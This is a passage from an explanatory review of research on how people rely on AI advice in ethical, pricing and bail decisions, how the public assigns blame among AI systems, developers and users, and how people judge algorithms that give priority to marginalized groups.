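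In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide which patient should receive a kidney. Recommendations from an AI with different values affected decisions more overall than those from an AI with similar values, which matches the pattern above for overall influence. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, found that demand for advice did not rise when it matched beliefs people already shared, and that the match hardly affected what they thought of its quality. This casts some doubt on the idea that people generally trust advisers who agree with them. The conflict with the 2022 study is limited, though, because the gap in perceived accuracy there was also small. Participants in that study had also watched the program make obvious mistakes,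 which may matter more than agreement itself.

The programs in the 2022 study were deliberately extreme. A real program would rarely make all its mistakes on the easiest questions, so the differences are probably smaller in practice.

### Helping people reach the same answer

Advice can be given to make people's decisions more accurate, or to make them more consistent with one another. Research has found that judges' sentences and property valuers' estimates vary considerably from person to person. In *(De)Noise* (2024), Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues tested ways of reducing this variation with 643 US participants, who estimated the prices of 30 apartments in New York.

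Participants first practised on ten apartments and saw their actual listing prices. They then priced the 30 apartments from basic facts such as floor area and monthly fees. Finally, they reviewed their estimates in one of five ways:

- One by one, without help.
- One by one, with a program's estimate of each price.
- In 15 pairs of apartments chosen at random.
- In 15 pairs that the participant had probably ranked in the opposite order to most people.
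- In pairs chosen the same way, with a statement of how most people would rank them.

Suppose a participant prices Apartment A at $600,000 and Apartment B at $900,000, but A is much larger and most people would expect it to cost more. In the fourth condition, a program shows her the two apartments side by side with her estimates, without explaining why it selected this pair. She can raise her estimate for A, lower her estimate for B, do both, or change neither. In the fifth condition, the program also displays a message that most people would consider A more expensive.

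In the table below, the gain in accuracy is how much closer estimates moved to the listing price on average, and the gain in consistency is how much closer they moved to the average estimate of all participants.

| Type of review | Estimates changed | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 29% | Not significant | Not significant |
| One by one, with price advice | 67% | $105,000 | $122,000 |
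| Random pairs | 29% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Selected pairs | 39% | $33,000 | $26,000 |
| Selected pairs, with majority's ranking | 43% | $28,000 | $26,000 |

Price advice worked best by a wide margin, partly because it covered all 30 apartments, whereas the pairs often repeated some apartments and left others out. People reviewing selected pairs changed 69% of their estimates for the apartments they saw again, about the same share as people with price advice. Another reason may be that participants tended to set their prices too low. Comparing two apartments can reveal that they are priced in the wrong order, but it cannot easily reveal that both prices are too low. In an additional analysis of how well people ranked the apartments, selected pairs reduced errors about as much as price advice did.

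Using selected pairs has the advantage of not requiring true prices. To build the program, the researchers asked 800 other people which apartment in a pair cost more. Twenty people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The researchers then trained the program to predict the majority's choice, giving more weight to confident answers. It predicted that choice correctly for 98% of pairs and matched the true order for 88.5%, which is why moving towards the majority also made people more accurate. The method would have spread any mistake that most people shared.

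An organisation could therefore use this method for tasks where the right answer is hard to find or does not exist, such as grading essays. But if there is no right answer, more agreement is not necessarily an improvement. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that people may disagree because they know different things, hold different moral views or have had different experiences, and that a push towards the majority can silence minorities. In the fairness ratings described in the previous section, for example, people who had attended a bail hearing objected more to the use of juvenile records, and a method that brought them into line with everyone else would have hidden this. The case for consistency is stronger when everyone is trying to estimate the same fact, or when two people with identical cases have a claim to equal treatment.

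The authors suggest that selected pairs without a stated ranking may suit settings where it would be wrong to steer people towards a particular answer. This is doubtful when the program chooses the pairs by comparing people with the majority. Hiding the majority's view in the experiment made no significant difference to how far people moved towards each other, so the method seems to steer them just as much without telling them.

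Direct advice may also fail to make people's judgments more consistent on harder tasks. In a pilot study on reoffending, participants received direct advice that was only 58% accurate. It had no significant effect on consistency because it increased agreement on some cases and reduced it on others, often by leading some people who had been right to change their minds.

### From laypeople to judges

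None of the four experiments tested judges. In the 2019 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that experimenting on real defendants would be unethical, and that judges given hypothetical cases would differ in experience and local attitudes, which the researchers could not control. The second argument is weaker, because randomly assigning judges to conditions would balance these differences if enough judges took part. Recruiting that many judges is probably the real obstacle.

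As is usual in vignette experiments, the participants were untrained and their answers had no real consequences. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) acknowledges these limits but argues that such studies can still reveal general patterns in how people work with algorithms.

The size of the effects is unlikely to carry over to judges. In the 2019 study people changed 7.6% of their answers, but with price advice in the apartment study they changed 67%. The advice on apartments was more accurate, and a tutorial had just shown participants how poor their own estimates were. If the influence of advice varies this much among laypeople, a figure from one task is weak evidence of how advice would affect a judge with years of experience, a full case file and the defendant in the room. Field research reviewed in the 2019 paper found that judges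 differ widely in how they use risk tools, and that practitioners often find ways to limit a tool's influence.

Some of the qualitative findings are more likely to hold for judges. The Wisconsin warnings failed in several versions of the experiment, and their failure doesn't seem to depend on the reader being a layperson. Judges may know more about the law, but one of the justices who decided the Loomis case wrote that the court itself had struggled to understand COMPAS. Written warnings alone will probably have little effect on judges' decisions, although a direct test could show otherwise.

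The payment results may also be relevant to judges, who are not paid to agree with a tool but may face pressure to do so. A judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice risks public blame if that person commits a crime. The *State v. Loomis* comment also describes wide support for risk tools among legal bodies and other judges. If judges respond to such pressure as the participants responded to money, they could follow the tool much more often than the unpaid participants did, whether or not its advice is good.

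The best evidence would come from working courts, where researchers have begun to run field experiments. A judge sees a tool's recommendation in some real cases and not in others, so researchers can measure its effect on actual decisions, which they cannot do with a survey of laypeople. Laboratory studies remain useful for comparing many kinds of warning, payment or error, since no court would allow researchers to test them all in real cases.

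## Public views on blame and on algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups

When a judge follows a program's bad prediction and someone suffers, the judge, the program and its developers all contributed to the harm. Gabriel Lima and Grgić-Hlača, in papers with Lima as first author, study whom the public holds responsible in such cases and whether people accept algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups.

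### Eight meanings of responsibility

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha separated eight meanings of responsibility and compared how far people apply each one to humans and to AI programs. For example, a lifeguard is responsible for swimmers' safety before anything goes wrong, and may be responsible in a different sense after a drowning.

Each participant read about eight real defendants from the ProPublica data. In the first experiment, with 200 people in the US, a new judge took advice from an AI program in four cases and from another human judge, hired as an adviser, in the other four. The judge always followed the advice. Participants rated statements about the adviser from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). In the second experiment, another 194 people rated an AI program or a human judge making the decision alone.

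The table shows how much higher participants rated humans than AI programs. Half of the participants read statements about preventing new crimes, like those in the table, and half read statements about protecting the defendant's rights. The researchers counted blame and praise as one meaning.

| Meaning | Statement | Gap for advisers | Gap for decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Has the authority to prevent further offences | 0.75 | 0.89 |
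| Power | Has the skills needed to prevent them | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Task | Has the task of preventing them | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Obligation | Should ensure that none occurs | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | Not significant |
| Cause | Led to the new offence, or prevented it | Not significant | Not significant |
| Blame | Deserves blame for the outcome | Not significant | Not significant |
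| Praise | Deserves praise for the outcome | Not significant | 0.46 |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | Not significant | Not significant |

Participants thought humans had more authority and skill, but blamed humans and programs about equally. Lima and colleagues suggest that blame depends on perceived causation, since participants also saw both as causing the outcome to a similar degree. The decision affected blame much more than who made it did. Participants assigned about one point more blame when the adviser or decision-maker favoured release than when they favoured jail.

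Participants assigned blame equally but not heavily. Of all the meanings of responsibility, they agreed least with blame and liability, and most with answerability. They could rate the AI program but not its developer, so some may have blamed the program because they had no way to blame the people who made it.

### Explanations, blame and compensation

The high ratings for answerability suggest that people want programs to justify their decisions. Some scholars also hope that explanations will help keep humans accountable for what programs do. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explainable AI, which aims to make a program's workings understandable, cannot solve all the responsibility problems that such programs create. They focus particularly on the corporations that develop the programs, and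 argue that current regulation fails to address the conflict between explainability and responsibility. The paper's four authors share this policy position. The surveys measure the public's opinions and don't show what Grgić-Hlača herself thinks.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested how explanations affect blame. Across three experiments, 1,153 people rated how much they blamed the AI system, its developer and its user, each on a scale from 0 to 6. In the first experiment, an AI system at a technology company rejects a job applicant named Taylor. The system either gives no reason, says that she lacks experience, or says that it rejected her because she is a woman.

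The sexist explanation made participants blame the developer and the company more, while the ordinary one did not change how much they blamed anyone. The version they read accounted for 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company and a statistically non-significant 1% for the AI system.

The other two experiments were set in a hospital, where an AI system wrongly classifies Taylor as a patient who can wait. In some versions she gets medication eight hours later, and in others she dies. Her death increased blame for the hospital more than for the developer or the AI system. A discriminatory explanation again mainly increased blame for the developer. The authors suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since developers decide how a system reasons and users decide where to rely on it.

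Blame for the AI system depended mostly on whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine. Lima and colleagues sorted 993 participants' written reasons into categories. People who described the machine as an actor in the decision blamed it 1.8 points more, and people who rejected the idea of blaming software blamed it 1.4 points less. A model that included these categories explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI system, compared with about 3% without them. This comparison overstates how much the reasons explain, because participants wrote them to justify the same ratings that the model predicts. For example, a participant who gives the machine no blame and then writes that software cannot be blamed is mostly repeating the rating in words.

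In these experiments, participants who treated the machine as an actor blamed its developer slightly more, contrary to the common worry that people will blame machines instead of the humans responsible. But participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale, so they could blame everyone heavily, whereas a court dividing up fault must assign shares that add up to 100%.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. Participants divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.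 In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Even the lower figure suggests that the company does not always take over the AI's share.

This affects how much compensation a victim receives. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and jurors find the company 60% at fault and a penniless user 40%. If each pays only its own share, the victim gets $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the company. Lima and colleagues suggest this kind of rule as a possible starting point, because people blame several parties at once. Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow version for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under either proposal, a victim would still lose some compensation if jurors shifted part of the machine's fault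 to them, because courts deduct the victim's own share first.

In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in legal damages in 37 scenarios. Participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. The amounts varied widely between scenarios, depending partly on how morally wrong the event seemed and whether it had victims.

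### Algorithms that give priority to marginalized groups

In the blame studies, discrimination against a disadvantaged group counts as a harm. An affirmative algorithm explicitly gives priority to members of historically marginalized groups. For example, such a risk tool might lower the scores of people from groups that the police have long watched more closely, on the grounds that their records overstate the risk they pose.

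In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima and colleagues tested what people think of such systems. They ran two experiments in the US, one on hiring with 598 people and one on bail with 595. All participants read about an algorithm that scores job applicants or defendants and recommends whom to interview or release. What they learned next depended on the type of algorithm:

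- Affirmative: among people with similar qualifications or criminal records, it more often recommends those from historically marginalized groups.
- Discriminatory: it more often recommends those from historically privileged groups.
- Fair: it is equally likely to recommend similar people from any group.
- Control: participants received no information about how it treats groups.

The descriptions did not name any groups or use the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory".

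"Fair" here means equal treatment regardless of group, which is only one view of fairness. Defenders of affirmative algorithms argue that equal treatment in an unjust society leaves the injustice in place. They also object that the same criminal record may mean different things depending on how closely the police watch a person. The bail description compares defendants with similar records and doesn't address this objection.

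The researchers also varied what participants did before they saw the algorithm. One group read two paragraphs explaining that companies or courts have long treated marginalized groups worse and still do, and then rated how fair hiring or bail decisions are in their country. A second group gave these ratings without reading the paragraphs, and a third did neither.

### Broad agreement and two splits

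Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it, each on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far the average ratings of the other algorithms fell below those of the fair one.

| Algorithm | Hiring: fairness | Hiring: support | Bail: fairness | Bail: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.67 | −0.59 | −1.14 | −0.81 |
| Affirmative | −1.22 | −0.94 | −1.99 | −1.71 |
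| Discriminatory | −2.11 | −2.02 | −2.24 | −2.08 |

People across the political spectrum and from different racial groups liked the fair algorithm and disliked the discriminatory one, although liberals disliked it more strongly. Participants rated the affirmative algorithm between the other two for hiring decisions, but about as badly as the discriminatory one for bail decisions.

The more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm. With each step towards the liberal end of a five-point political scale, the gap in support between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms grew by 0.55 points, or about 2.2 points across the whole scale. Participants' race made no significant difference to their opinions of the hiring algorithms.

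In the bail experiment, participants who did not identify as White rated the affirmative algorithm 0.79 points fairer than White participants did and supported it 0.94 points more. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other three algorithms. Gender did not significantly affect how people judged the different types of algorithm in either experiment.

Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals in the hiring study and racial minorities in the bail study saw affirmative algorithms as positively as fair ones, while conservatives and White participants saw them as negatively as discriminatory ones. The statistics in their appendix support the claim about conservatives and White participants much better than the claim about liberals and minorities. They imply that even the most liberal participants rated the affirmative hiring algorithm roughly 1.2 points less fair than the fair one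 and supported it about 0.7 points less. In the bail study, participants who did not identify as White rated the affirmative algorithm about 1.4 points less fair and supported it about 1 point less. Liberals and minorities were more open to affirmative algorithms than conservatives and White participants were, but on average they still preferred equal treatment.

The contrast between politics in hiring and race in bail is also less certain than it looks. Liberals tended to favour the affirmative algorithm more in bail too, but the pattern was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not test whether the two domains differed. They offer two possible reasons for a difference: race is especially prominent in American debates about criminal justice, and hiring is a competition in which choosing one person means rejecting another.

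### Why information about injustice did not help

Reading about past and present discrimination had no significant effect on opinions of any algorithm. Lima and colleagues had expected it to increase support for affirmative algorithms, which make sense only if some groups are disadvantaged.

Participants who read the text before judging bail decisions rated those decisions about half a point less fair than those who did not. In hiring, the text lowered only the rating of how fairly companies reach their decisions, by 0.29 points. The hiring comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the group that would read the text a week after the other group. In both domains, participants on average already considered current decisions somewhat unfair. People can evidently think a system is unjust without accepting priority for marginalized groups as the remedy.

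The authors attribute this to disagreement about who is marginalized. They draw on a theory by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Samuel Pratt, who argue that people judge an act by comparing it with a model case in which someone harms a vulnerable victim. On this theory, people who see different groups as vulnerable will reach different moral judgments.

Lima and colleagues asked participants which groups they considered historically marginalized in their country. About 82% named a racial or ethnic group, 23% mentioned women or men, 16% people with low incomes, and 13% LGBTQ+ people. Liberals were more likely to name each of these groups except people with low incomes. In the bail study, White participants were less likely than others to name racial groups. People who showed more support for affirmative algorithms therefore often saw more groups as marginalized.

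This fits the theory, but other results fit it less well. Men in the hiring study were much less likely than other participants to name women or LGBTQ+ people, yet their opinions of the affirmative algorithm were about the same. In the bail study, 84% of participants named a racial group, but the affirmative algorithm was still unpopular. The researchers did not report whether individuals who named more groups were more likely to support it. Some participants may agree about who is marginalized and still object in principle to treating people differently by group.

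If so, better information about disadvantage would not settle the dispute. The authors think personal stories of discrimination might persuade people when their general text did not, and they suggest that designers present affirmative algorithms as a matter of justice instead of stressing the preference for certain groups. They did not test either idea. The second could also backfire, because people who approve of an algorithm without realising that it gives some groups priority may object when they find out. According to the authors, the affirmative hiring and bail algorithms they described would probably be illegal in the US, where the Supreme Court has ruled against affirmative action in university admissions, although European Union law might allow similar systems.
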